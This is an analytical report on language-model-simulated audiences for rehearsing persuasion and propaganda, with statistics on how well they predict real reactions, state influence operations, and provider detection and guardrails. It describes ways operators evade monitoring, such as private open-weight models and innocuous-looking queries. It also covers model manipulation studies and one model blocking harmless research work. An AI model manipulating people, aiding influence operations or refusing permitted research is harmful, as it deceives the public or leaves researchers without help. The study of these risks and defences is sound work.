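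Some of the findings are therefore easy to over-interpret. Flag waving raised a score called "Intent: Agreeing" by 0.10, which Volkova and colleagues interpret as a sign that the technique increases compliance, but the study had no readers whose compliance could be measured. Their two statistical methods also gave different results. One showed rewriting raising the sadness score by about 0.76 whichever of eight language models did the rewriting, while the other showed no effect above 0.05 for any of them. The 0.76 estimate probably comes from the set-up or the statistics, because it hardly varies between eight very different models.

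The conference abstract nevertheless says that content from this process "simultaneously suppresses false belief and increases constructive sharing". *Proactive Defense* measured neither belief nor sharing, and in November 2025 it listed simulated populations as future work. The abstract presents them as part of the system but gives no figures for their accuracy.

Volkova is more cautious in an interview with Military.com, *Cognitive Warfare and the Modeling of Human Behavior* (2026). She calls validation "totally understudied", particularly for whole populations, and says that language models alone are not enough to model human behaviour. She compares simulated and real discussions on their topics, sentiment, trends over time and patterns of contact. These checks would expose a badly wrong simulation, but they would not show whether a planner could use it to predict which of two messages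 will work. To test that, Aptima would need to predict the effects of messages already tested on people in the region, as Hewitt and colleagues did with American experiments.

Aptima is less careful in its marketing, which describes the agents as "validated". But its *What we do* separates products "proven" in the field from research in progress, and lists a testing environment for "offensive and defensive influence operations" under research. BRIES is best classed as a funded project with some working parts.

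In a post arguing for a system to rehearse information operations, Aptima complains that military staff measure sentiment only after a story has spread and send out messages without rigorous testing. The argument is reasonable, but rehearsal would help staff find failures earlier only if messages failed with the simulated population where they would fail with the real one. Aptima also counts the use of unvalidated AI systems among the risks it says the military wrongly tolerates.

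BRIES also shows how hard it is to separate defence from attack. Defenders need realistic attacks to practise on, so a companion paper, *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (2025), describes 134,136 machine-written attacks on 972 news articles from ten agencies. The researchers withheld the exact instructions used to generate them. Volkova and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their defensive techniques for attack. A system that measures how well a message resists distortion can also measure which distortion does the most damage.

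### What is known about GoLaxy

GoLaxy is the Chinese company most often mentioned in discussions of automated propaganda. Its system scans public social media and produces tailored propaganda, according to The Intercept, which summarises reporting by the *New York Times* and an essay by Brett Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, and Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official. The *Times* reported that GoLaxy had run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and had collected data on members of Congress and other influential Americans.

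These serious claims concern watching people and writing to them. The account doesn't describe GoLaxy testing messages on a simulated audience first. The company might be able to build personas for such tests from the profiles it reportedly collects, but that is a guess.

Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies hybrid threats, considers it highly likely that China-linked groups will keep improving their use of AI while Russia lags behind (*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, 2026). Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, describe 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions. The files propose networks of Wikipedia-style sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence what chatbots tell their users, rather than using language models to rehearse campaigns.

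### What operators are known to use models for

The best evidence of actual use comes from companies that run language models and can see what some customers do with them. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation that OpenAI named Dark Clark and an Iranian one it named Bogus Bylines.

The Russians ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them producing campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But they also used it to fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Much of what the centre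 published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

This operation had an unusually wide reach. OpenAI rated it Category 5, the highest rating it has given any operation it has disrupted, and officials denied some of the operation's claims. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) notes that they posted more after the war between the United States and Iran began. Their AI-written social media comments appear to have attracted little attention. Both operations seem to have gained their reach through borrowed credibility, and there is no sign that it depended on carefully tested wording.

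Other cases show a similar range of tasks:

- A China-linked operation in 2025 used ChatGPT to write posts and account biographies, translate messages and analyse data, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). It also produced what looked like marketing material for its own services.
- In a case made public in February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026)).
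- OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that produced comments and cartoons about American trade policy. They also used ChatGPT to help design systems for monitoring social media.
- OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) covers another probably Chinese group, which generated posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that neither this campaign nor the one on tariffs appears to have been effective.
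- A Russia-linked group built a fake institute with ChatGPT's help and tried to plant fabricated papers on academic websites. Its posts reached few people (Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*).

None of these uses involves rehearsing a message on a simulated audience. The data-centre group came closest in technique, because it had the model take on the voices of many different Americans, but it used them to write posts rather than to judge posts, as a rehearsal would. The monitoring systems would measure only the reactions of real people who had already seen the material.

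Covert operators may need rehearsal less than election campaigns do. If a fake account posts a dull message, the operator loses almost nothing and can try another. Some operators even train on the real public. Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026) describes how BlackCore, an Israeli company that sells influence operations, taught Angolan government employees partly by having them launch a real operation under supervision. Rehearsal becomes more valuable when one failure could expose the whole operation, or when a message can go out only once, as with a forged document released just before a vote.

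### Why the lack of cases is weak evidence

All of these cases come from OpenAI, which can observe only what people do with its own models. A careful operator can run an open-weight model privately. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* suggests that professional operations may choose to run the whole process this way. Open models would probably be good enough, given how well they did in the *Nature* study.

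An older cost model from CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares paying people to write posts, using a provider's language model, and running an open model privately. The provider's model is often the most capable, but each output carries some chance that the provider will notice and cut off access. CSET estimates that a chance of about 1% per output may be enough to make a propagandist switch to an open model.

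The model concerns writing, but a role-played rehearsal needs many more outputs. Testing 20 drafts on 500 simulated people takes 10,000 answers. At a 1% risk per answer, an operator should expect about 100 detections, and even at 0.01% should expect one. The real risk is probably lower, because a simulated shopkeeper's opinion of a leaflet looks much more innocent than a batch of fake posts. An operator who instead asks a language model to forecast which draft will work best needs only a few outputs and may never be noticed. Rehearsals are likely to be missing from providers' reports, because operators have moved them to private machines or because they look like market research.

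CSET also expects some small campaigns to keep using commercial models even when they know the provider is watching. The published cases may therefore over-represent operators who are small, careless or unconcerned about losing an account.

A state that rehearses privately still has to find out whether its simulation is accurate. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that it remains uncertain whether foreign influence campaigns change public opinion at all. Operators can count views and shares, but they seldom have a control group, so they usually cannot tell whether the simulation correctly predicted the campaign's effect.

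## How much of a rehearsal carries over to real people

Simulated audiences have matched real ones best on average reactions to very different messages, and worst on how one person reacts to one message. Few of the campaigns run inside simulated networks, or the products sold to political parties and armed forces, have been compared with results from real people. The studies in the rows below use different measures, so their numbers can't be used to rank them.

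| Source | What the model simulated or forecast | Human outcome | How well it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | 70 survey experiments on many topics | Measured effects | r = 0.85, with sizes overstated about twofold |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Rival messages in megastudies | Measured effects | r = 0.47 in surveys, 0.27 in the field |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Reactions to vaccine posts | Change in vaccination intentions | r = 0.49, or 0.96 after adjustment for noise |
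| Chen and colleagues | Conclusions of 276 field experiments | Published conclusions | 78% correct, against 33% for guessing |
| Chen, Chen and Li | One poster's reaction to one argument | Whether the poster awarded a delta | κ from 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Peng and colleagues | Digital twins' answers to new questions | The same people's answers | Average r = 0.20 |
| El and Zou | Shoppers choosing between two sales pitches | Choices of 38 people | Trained writer preferred by 55.9% in simulation, 56.2% among people |
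| Zhang and colleagues | Residents urged to flee a wildfire | Role-players' decisions | The system that did worst in simulation did best with people |
| Olejnik and colleagues; Nasim and Fay | Whole campaigns in social networks | None | Unknown |
| Aptima | Foreign populations' reactions | Similarity to real posts only | Unknown for changes of opinion |
| Vendors of synthetic voters | Reactions to political advertisements | None published for rival advertisements | Unknown |

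### Why the match varies

Averaging explains much of the gap between predictions for groups and for individuals. A person's answer depends on moods, habits and experiences that no persona includes, but most of these influences cancel out across a thousand people. Suppose the true effects of a set of messages have a standard deviation of 1 point, while people's answers to any one message have a standard deviation of 50. A forecast that gave only the exact effect of each message would have a correlation of 1 with the average effects but about 0.02 with individual answers. Simulated people could therefore still rank messages usefully for a large audience, despite the poor agreement on ChangeMyView. However, averaging cannot remove errors that all the simulated people share, such as a bias against new arguments.

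The spread of the true effects matters just as much. Suppose a simulation's errors have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, the simulation's results will have a correlation of about 0.92 with them. That correlation falls to 0.61 if the standard deviation of the true effects is 1 point, and to 0.22 if it is 0.3 points, the figure for presidential advertisements in 2020, even though the simulation is equally accurate in all three cases. A campaign choosing between polished versions of one message is in the worst position, because the differences it wants to detect are the smallest.

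Survey experiments also suit language models unusually well, since a participant reads a text and then answers a question about it. Actually getting vaccinated, by contrast, depends on things the text may not mention, such as having a free afternoon and perhaps bus fare. The lower correlation for field megastudies fits this explanation, although those studies also tested different interventions. Accuracy also depends on subject matter. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, one large replication project found that models reproduced 77% of main effects in general but only 42% when a study dealt with race, gender or another socially sensitive topic.

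Simulated readers usually read everything the software gives them, without distractions. Suppose message A shifts its readers by 4 points and message B by 2, but only 5% of people who encounter A stop to read it, compared with 20% for B. Averaged over everyone who encounters each message, the shift is 0.2 points for A and 0.4 for B, so B has the larger effect. An opponent's reply or a week's delay could put A ahead again. Network simulators include feeds and rivals, but their designers had to assume who notices what.

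Training a writer on the simulator's scores can make those scores match real people's responses less closely, because the training favours whatever the simulator overrates. El and Zou found a close match, but after only light training.

### What an imperfect ranking is worth

The calculation used earlier for simulated voters and political advertisements applies to any imperfect ranking. If a campaign drafts n messages and sends out the one with the highest simulated score, the expected gain over an average message is

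gain = r × σ × m(n)

Here r is the correlation between simulated scores and true effects, and σ is the standard deviation of the true effects. m(n) is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies on average. It grows slowly, from 1.16 for 5 messages to 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

The megastudy correlations of 0.47 and 0.27 are raw figures, which noise in the human data has lowered. If real differences made up about 60% of the variation in the survey results and two-thirds of it in the field results, the correlations with the true effects would be 0.61 and 0.33. With 100 messages and an assumed σ of 1 point, the gains are:

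- 0.61 × 1 × 2.51 = 1.5 points
- 0.33 × 1 × 2.51 = 0.8 points

If these effects held outside the survey, a health department writing to 200,000 residents would get about 3,100 or 1,700 more people vaccinated than with an average letter.

The same correlation can be turned into a number of human respondents. A pretest on people measures each true effect plus some sampling error. With N people per message and answers that have a standard deviation of s, the error has a variance of s²/N. Error in the shared control group shifts every estimate equally, so it leaves the ranking alone. The correlation between measured and true effects is then

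r = σ / √(σ² + s²/N)

which rearranges to

N = (s²/σ²) × r² / (1 − r²)

A yes-or-no question on which people split evenly has an s of 50 points. To reach a correlation of 0.61, the pretest needs 2,500 × 0.372 / 0.628, or about 1,500 people per message. To reach 0.33, it needs about 300. Testing all 100 messages would therefore take roughly 150,000 people for the higher correlation or 31,000 for the lower. At $2.50 each, the price Hewitt and colleagues assumed for testing political advertisements, the pretest would cost about $370,000 or $76,000. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a general measure of this kind, the "equivalent sample size", which is the amount of human data a model's predictions are worth.

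The same arithmetic supports the advice to narrow the options by simulation and then test the remaining ones on real people. Suppose the campaign can survey 15,000 people. If it tests ten randomly chosen messages on 1,500 people each and sends out the best one, it gains about 0.9 points. If it first uses the simulation to pick the top ten of 100 messages and then tests those the same way, it gains about 1.7 points when r is 0.61 and 1.4 when r is 0.33. The weaker simulation reduces the gain by only about 0.3 points because testing on real people corrects many of its mistakes.

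### Where the calculation breaks down

These gains depend on several assumptions:

- Effects and scores follow bell curves, and the correlation is as strong among the best messages as among the rest. A simulation that recognises terrible drafts but can't separate the good ones might have a respectable r and still be little help in choosing a winner.
- The 100 messages are independent. A language model asked for 100 drafts may return many versions of a few ideas. With only ten distinct ideas, m(n) is 1.54, and the larger gain falls from 1.5 points to 0.9.
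- The true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. At the 0.3 points found for presidential advertisements, the gain would be under half a point even if r stayed at 0.61, and it would probably be lower.
- The correlation holds for this topic, audience and moment. The megastudies are the best available guide, but their messages were not written for the campaign in question.
- The outcome in the test is the one the campaign wants. If effects fade before election day, the gain shrinks, and if they fade at different rates, the ranking may change too.
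- The human pretest uses a yes-or-no question and no other information about the respondents. If a finer scale or adjustment for prior opinions cut s to 25 points, about 370 people per message would match a correlation of 0.61, and the simulation would save much less.

The calculation fails most badly when someone writes the messages to score well on the simulator. Each score combines the message's true effect with an error that reflects the simulator's biases. At a correlation of 0.61, the errors vary about 1.3 times as much as the true effects. If rewriting triples the variation in the errors and leaves the true effects unchanged, the correlation drops to 0.25 and the gain to 0.6 points. If the simulator gives high scores to features that real readers dislike, the correlation can turn negative, in which case the top-scoring message will on average be worse than one picked at random.

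The comparison with 1,500 respondents also no longer holds at that point. Writers can learn to exploit a simulator's errors because it repeats them every time, whereas the errors in a human pretest come mostly from who happened to take part and can't be exploited this way. A campaign that rewrites its messages over many rounds should therefore measure r on the final messages, because r measured on the first drafts will be too high.

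### What counts as a test of transfer

Most claims that a simulation works rest on what *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Jessica Hullman and three colleagues, February 2026) calls heuristic validation. A researcher shows that simulated and human answers agree in some cases, then treats them as interchangeable in related cases where no human data exist. The paper accepts this for exploration but not for confirming an effect, because agreement in one setting doesn't guarantee agreement in another.

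Replacing people outright with a model would be justified if two conditions held, which draw on econometric work by Ludwig and colleagues. The model must not have trained on the scenarios in question, or its success on them will overstate its success on new ones. Its errors must also leave the quantity being estimated unchanged, which is much stricter than requiring the errors to be small. If a simulation overstates one message's effect by 1 point and understates another's by 1 point, it can reverse a real difference of 1 point, although its average error is zero. In one demonstration, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

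A researcher can check the first condition by using messages newer than the model. Checking the second requires human answers to the messages being compared, and a researcher who had those answers would not need the simulation to replace them.

Simulated rankings are also less precise than they look. A simulation that ranks 100 messages may only be able to tell the top third from the bottom third, so the message in 3rd place may not be better than the one in 9th. Hullman and her colleagues suggest that researchers should routinely publish their simulated results next to the human ones, which would show how precise the rankings are in each field. There is still little such evidence. In a review they cite of 53 studies comparing models with human participants, only Hewitt and colleagues compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human forecasts.

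Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, recommends safeguards including human baselines that researchers register in advance and separate accuracy figures for each important subgroup. She also advises generating each simulated person independently, because when the software creates them one after another in a single conversation, later answers can depend on the arbitrary order of earlier ones. Because simulated answers vary too little, a large simulated sample gives misleadingly precise results.

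A campaign can test its simulation as a vendor should, by recording every forecast before trying a random selection of the messages on people, but it needs many messages. Even if the human experiment had no sampling error, a correlation of 0.61 between forecasts and results across 20 messages would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.83. The simulation could be poor or excellent, so a vendor's reported success on a dozen advertisements shows very little. With 100 messages, the interval would narrow to about 0.47 to 0.72.

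### Combining a few people with many simulated ones

Statistical calibration keeps the simulation but uses human answers to correct it. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain the most common version, prediction-powered inference. To estimate an average opinion, a researcher needs predictions for a large number of people, N, and real answers from a small random sample, n:

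estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

Here f is the model's prediction from a person's characteristics, x̃ⱼ describes someone in the large file, and yᵢ is the real answer of a surveyed person with characteristics xᵢ. Suppose the health department has predictions for 100,000 residents, and they average 62 on the intention scale. It surveys 500 residents. The model predicted an average of 61 for this group, but their real answers average 52. The correction is 52 − 61 = −9, so the estimate is 62 − 9 = 53.

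The method corrects for a model's bias in either direction, as long as the survey and the large file represent the same population and the model was not trained on the survey's answers. The simulation makes the estimate more precise. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variation in people's answers, n respondents give about the same precision as n / (1 − R²) respondents would without the simulation. With an R² of 0.10, the 500 residents give about the precision of 556.

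Actual gains are about that small. Across 83 outcomes in two American surveys, Wei and Zhu found that conventional statistical models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size by about 7% to 12% when estimating averages, and language models increased it by less. An earlier project described by Hullman and her colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which at best gave the same precision as 11,275 human decisions.

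This is consistent with the claim that a simulation can be worth 1,500 respondents per message, because the two results depend on different predictions. R² measures how well the model predicts each person's answer, the hardest task in the comparison table, while the ranking formula depends only on how well it predicts differences between messages. For a campaign with many messages, the simulation is therefore mainly useful for choosing which ones to test, and much less useful for measuring the effect of any one.

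In an experiment, researchers can make the correction separately for people who saw the message and people who did not. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, show that if the predictions vary as much as the real answers, the full correction adds noise when the correlation between the two is below 0.5 within each group. They recommend ordinary regression instead, treating the prediction as another participant characteristic, like age. Regression gives a useless prediction almost no weight, so it should not make the estimate less precise except in very small samples. If the correlation is ρ, regression reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² of its original value.

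Arbour and colleagues tried this on two experiments that compared opt-in with opt-out wording, using digital twins of the 600 participants in each. For green energy, the human data showed an effect of about 25 percentage points, but using the twins to fill in missing answers gave an estimate of −20. For organ donation, the human data showed an effect of 4 points, and the estimate using the twins was −28. The full correction removed the bias but increased the variance by 8% for green energy and 36% for organ donation. Regression reduced the variance by 14% and 2%, respectively.

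The gains were smaller still for behaviour. In an email marketing trial, a language model's predictions cut the variance by 1.1%, while a simple statistical model using the same customer records cut it by 2.9%. In a trial on a large online platform, the predictions cut it by 1.3%, while using each user's own past behaviour cut it by 15.5%. A campaign that already has good records of its audience will get little extra precision from simulating that audience.

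Other designs differ mainly in what they guarantee. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive estimates that are unbiased even in small experiments, and provide software for dividing a budget between human participants and model predictions. The method in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) lets the correction vary between kinds of people. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) covers how to divide a small human sample among several questions. As a rule, more respondents should go to questions where the model's errors vary most.

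These guarantees apply to the method's performance over many repetitions, so a single small sample can still give a bad correction by chance. Once a campaign has recruited enough people to estimate the correction well, their answers alone may be good enough.

### Calibrating on a campaign's own data

A campaign with records of past tests can also learn how simulated responses translate into real ones and apply that translation to new messages. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) of Spotify identify two assumptions that make this valid. Surrogacy means that knowing which message people saw doesn't help predict their real response once the campaign knows the simulated response and the audience's characteristics. Comparability means that the translation learned from past human data still holds for the new simulated data.

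The researchers tried the method on 417 Upworthy tests that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that was not. Among real visitors, the question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's average predictions implied a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. Calibrating the predictions with two flexible statistical methods raised the estimated drop to 0.079 and 0.072 points. The paper describes this as closing the gap because the remaining difference could be due to chance, but the calibrated estimates were still about a third too small.

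Calibration is least reliable for a new kind of message. Suppose the health department calibrates its simulation on letters about convenience, then writes one that tells residents how many of their neighbours have been vaccinated. If social pressure moves people in a way that the simulated answers miss, the old translation will be wrong, and no amount of past data can reveal it. Persson and colleagues note that the assumptions are hardest to defend in exactly the cases where simulation would be most useful. They recommend a pilot on people, with its size chosen to minimise the expected loss:

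L(n) = n × c + N × ℓ × P(n)

Here n is the number of people in the pilot, c the cost of each, N the number who will receive the message, ℓ the loss per recipient from a wrong decision, and P(n) the chance of a serious error after the pilot. Suppose the department will write to 200,000 residents, a wrong choice costs $0.50 per resident, and the chance of one is 30% without a pilot. The expected loss is $30,000. A pilot of 4,000 people at $2.50 each costs $10,000. If it halves the chance of error, the total falls to $25,000, so the pilot is worthwhile. For a town of 20,000, the same pilot would raise the total from $3,000 to $11,500. (All these figures are invented.)

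An online campaign can pilot its messages while it runs. *LOLA* (2024) describes a system that starts with a model's predictions of which headline will do best and updates them as visitors click. It sends most traffic to headlines that are doing well, but sends uncertain ones enough visitors to measure how well they do. In a replay of Upworthy's data, it beat both a standard test and a version without the model's predictions, especially when traffic was scarce. The predictions helped even though, on their own, they were only marginally better than chance at picking the best headline.

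The outcome the campaign records limits how good the correction can be. An election campaign that surveys voters in randomly assigned groups can calibrate its simulation against opinions, while a covert operator who sees only clicks and shares can calibrate it only against attention.

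## What model providers, platforms and regulators can detect

A covert operator who calibrates a simulation on real clicks has to publish something, which leaves evidence such as account creation dates, the timing and wording of posts, and records of who bought advertisements. Failed attempts also help investigators, because ten accounts trying variations of one story are easier to connect than a single account posting the best version. Rehearsal moves much of this trial and error off the platform, so at most a model provider or a simulation vendor sees the rejected drafts.

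### What each party can see

| Party | Live test on a platform | Rehearsal on a provider's model | Rehearsal on a private open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Nothing, unless its model wrote the posts | Queries, answers and account details | Nothing |
| Simulation vendor, if there is one | Only what the client shares | Client, messages, target audience and scores | The same, if the vendor runs the model |
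| Platform | Accounts, posts, timing and advertisers | Nothing until the campaign starts | Nothing until the campaign starts |
| Government | Public posts and whatever platforms hand over | Whatever the provider or vendor hands over | Little, without an informant or a search |

A simulation vendor sees the most, because it knows who the client is, which messages the client tried and whom the client wants to reach. The model provider sees much less when the client goes through a vendor, because its customer is then the vendor, whose account may mix queries for a shampoo brand, a charity and a foreign ministry.

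Anthropic's usage policy requires businesses that build on its models to keep influence operations off their own products, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Psychological Manipulation and Deceptive Content*, a third-party summary. This requirement is only as effective as each business's own checks, and a business that earns money from every campaign has some reason not to check carefully.

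Rehearsal reduces platforms' ability to detect a campaign less than the table might suggest. The fake accounts still have to post, and rehearsal removes none of the signs of coordination that Olejnik and colleagues describe. But it can deprive platforms of early warning, because the campaign may already be polished when it first appears.

Governments depend mostly on what companies report, and also on legal orders and intelligence work. Some governments want the technique for themselves, as US Special Operations Command's list shows, which gives them a conflict of interest as supervisors.

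### Guardrails on prediction

Most safeguards on language models concern what the model writes. When GPT-4 predicted which existing posts would most discourage vaccination, a filter that checked its answers for harmful text would have found none, because they were only estimates. Hewitt and colleagues proposed second-order guardrails that would cover such predictions too, with exemptions for legitimate research. Bickley also suggests protections against using AI to rank, optimise or target harmful persuasion.

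A guardrail of this kind has to detect that the material is harmful and that the user wants to know how an audience will react to it. Both are feasible, but detecting harmful material is harder than it sounds, because some of the content that did most to discourage vaccination on Facebook was accurate news. A guardrail limited to falsehoods would miss that content, but extending it to anything that might lower vaccination rates would also cover ordinary journalism.

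The guardrail also has to infer what the user will do with the answer, which is usually not clear from the request. Suppose ten rumours about a new vaccine are circulating, and someone asks a model which three would put off the most parents. A health agency would use the answer to decide which rumours to correct first, a content moderator to decide which to send to human reviewers first, and a propagandist to decide which to spread. All three need the same ranking, so refusing it to the propagandist also means refusing it to the agency.

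Legitimate users already run into this problem. Lantern, an online research digest, describes a 2026 study, *Dual Standards*, in which researchers tried to use several language models to judge how heavily other models had moderated their answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every attempt on safety grounds, although the judgments contained nothing harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed the whole task. Thresholds therefore differ between companies, and a strict guardrail at one may mainly affect which company's model people use.

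### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, because malicious rehearsals are presumably rare. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions in which users ask how an audience would react to a message, and 200 of them are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

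| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 9,998 | 989,802 | 999,800 |
| Total | 10,178 | 989,822 | 1,000,000 |

Only 180 of the 10,178 flags are right, or 1.8%. In general, the share of flags that are right is

p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the proportion of sessions that are malicious, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. Catching more malicious sessions barely helps. If the detector caught all 200, the share would still be under 2%. Cutting false alarms helps a great deal: at a rate of 0.1%, about 15% of flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate session in 5,500.

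A provider that refused every flagged session would turn away about 55 legitimate sessions for each malicious one it stopped. Having a person review each flag for ten minutes would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of one person's work.

The problem gets worse if the more careful operators move to private models. With 50 malicious sessions left instead of 200, less than 0.5% of the sessions flagged by the same detector would be malicious.

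### Context, customer checks and volume

A provider can do better by looking at more than one session. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) studied how a model can help someone do harm over a long conversation in which no single request stands out. They built a benchmark of 12 such scenarios and a monitor that tracks where the conversation is heading and steers the model towards safer answers. The monitor reduced harm substantially without blocking too many legitimate requests.

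A rehearsal often consists of many short sessions, since each simulated person starts afresh, so the monitor would have to track accounts as well as conversations. Suppose the 200 malicious sessions come from 10 accounts with 20 sessions each, and the rest come from about 200,000 accounts with five each. The provider reviews an account only if the detector has flagged at least three of its sessions. If false alarms occurred at random, the provider would review all ten malicious accounts and only about two innocent ones.

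But some legitimate users set off false alarms far more often than others. Suppose 300 of the legitimate accounts belong to health agencies, moderators and researchers who work on harmful posts and set off the detector nearly every time. The provider would then have to review about 311 accounts, and only 3% of them would be malicious. Counting flags per account removes the accidental alarms but not those caused by people's ordinary work, and a second-order guardrail is supposed to exempt those people.

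Customer checks address this group. If 280 of those 300 accounts had registered their purpose and the provider had verified it, about 31 accounts would remain, a third of them malicious, and a small team could review them all.

Other fields have precedents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows trusted users to be exempted from the filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Security professionals can also apply to the company's Cyber Verification Program to use some models for work that its safeguards would otherwise restrict, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists user verification and account moderation among the safeguards it may apply to models with dangerous capabilities.

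People who study persuasion are harder to verify than people in these fields. A biologist usually belongs to a laboratory with its own safety rules, but anyone can have a good reason to study a rumour, including a parents' group or a journalist who cannot safely give their name. Covert operators have also set up fake research centres, so an institutional affiliation proves little. A provider would need to check the people, funding and research plan, and keep the process short enough for a health agency to use during an outbreak.

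A role-played rehearsal takes thousands of similar queries, so reviewing high-volume use may reveal it. Bojić and colleagues found that their simulated Serbians predicted individual reactions only weakly, but they warn that persona prompts need no training data and little expertise, and that someone who runs thousands of them may gain a useful advantage overall. However, pollsters and advertisers produce the same pattern, and a user who asks for a direct forecast needs very few queries. High volume alone is therefore weak grounds for suspicion, though it is a reason to look at an account that has other warning signs.

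These numbers are a reason not to refuse every request to rank harmful messages. A narrower guardrail is easier to defend. The model would refuse when the user states a harmful aim or the account shows other signs of a covert operation, and would otherwise answer, with a record kept for reviewers to consult. Some propagandists would get their ranking, but they could get it anyway from an open-weight model, given how well such models predicted experiments in the *Nature* study. Under a broad guardrail, health agencies that lost access to the best models would have to use weaker ones. The case for a broad guardrail would be stronger if evidence showed that private models predict reactions to harmful posts much less well than the leading commercial ones.

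### How laboratories measure persuasion

A provider also needs to know how persuasive its own models are, and laboratories often test this by having the models try to persuade other models. In MakeMePay, a test from OpenAI, one model plays a con artist and a second plays the mark, who has $100. The score is the average amount the con artist obtains. The mark's instructions are to allocate the money rationally, according to *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026). In MakeMeSay, also from OpenAI, the persuader has to get the other model to say a secret codeword without letting it notice that this is the aim.

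Other tests look more like a rehearsal. One has the model try to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat over five rounds, then compares the person's stated intentions after the first and last rounds. Another has the model try to convince a simulated person of a false factual claim.

These tests rank models in quite different orders, which they shouldn't if they all measure persuasiveness. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same 15 models, with the same simulated target and judge wherever a test needed them. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average rank correlation was only 0.25.

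With 15 models, the correlation between any two tests has a standard error of about 0.27, so a single correlation means little. But when Dementaviciute and colleagues split each test's items in half, the two halves gave consistent results, so random noise is unlikely to explain why results differ between tests.

Refusals partly explain why the tests disagree. A model that declines to play a con artist usually scores zero, just like one that tries and fails. Suppose model A refuses half the time but succeeds in 60% of the attempts it makes, while model B never refuses and succeeds in 35%. Counting refusals as failures gives A 30% and B 35%, although A is the better persuader. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that refusals lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter.

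Results also depended on the kind of task. Results from tests of rational persuasion, which relies on open argument and evidence, were moderately consistent with one another, and most tracked a model's general ability. Results from manipulation tests were not consistent with those or with one another. An earlier study cited by Dementaviciute and colleagues compared six models in six manipulation settings and found an average rank correlation of only 0.055. A single "persuasion score" in a company's safety report therefore describes one setting and does little to predict results in another.

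Some tests record only whether a model tries to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) uses a model judge to detect attempts to persuade people on harmful topics. The attempts became rarer over ten turns of conversation. To check the judge, three researchers labelled a sample of messages, and their agreement with one another was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Such tests avoid the problem of unrealistic targets because they ignore whether the target gives in, but a provider cannot use them to estimate how much damage the attempts would do.

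King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes nine Google DeepMind studies of AI manipulation with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers measured participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to talk with a model or to a comparison condition without AI, then measured attitudes and behaviour again. In some conversations, the model had explicit instructions to manipulate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports the results, which cover public policy, finance and health. Participants had real stakes so that researchers could measure decisions as well as opinions.

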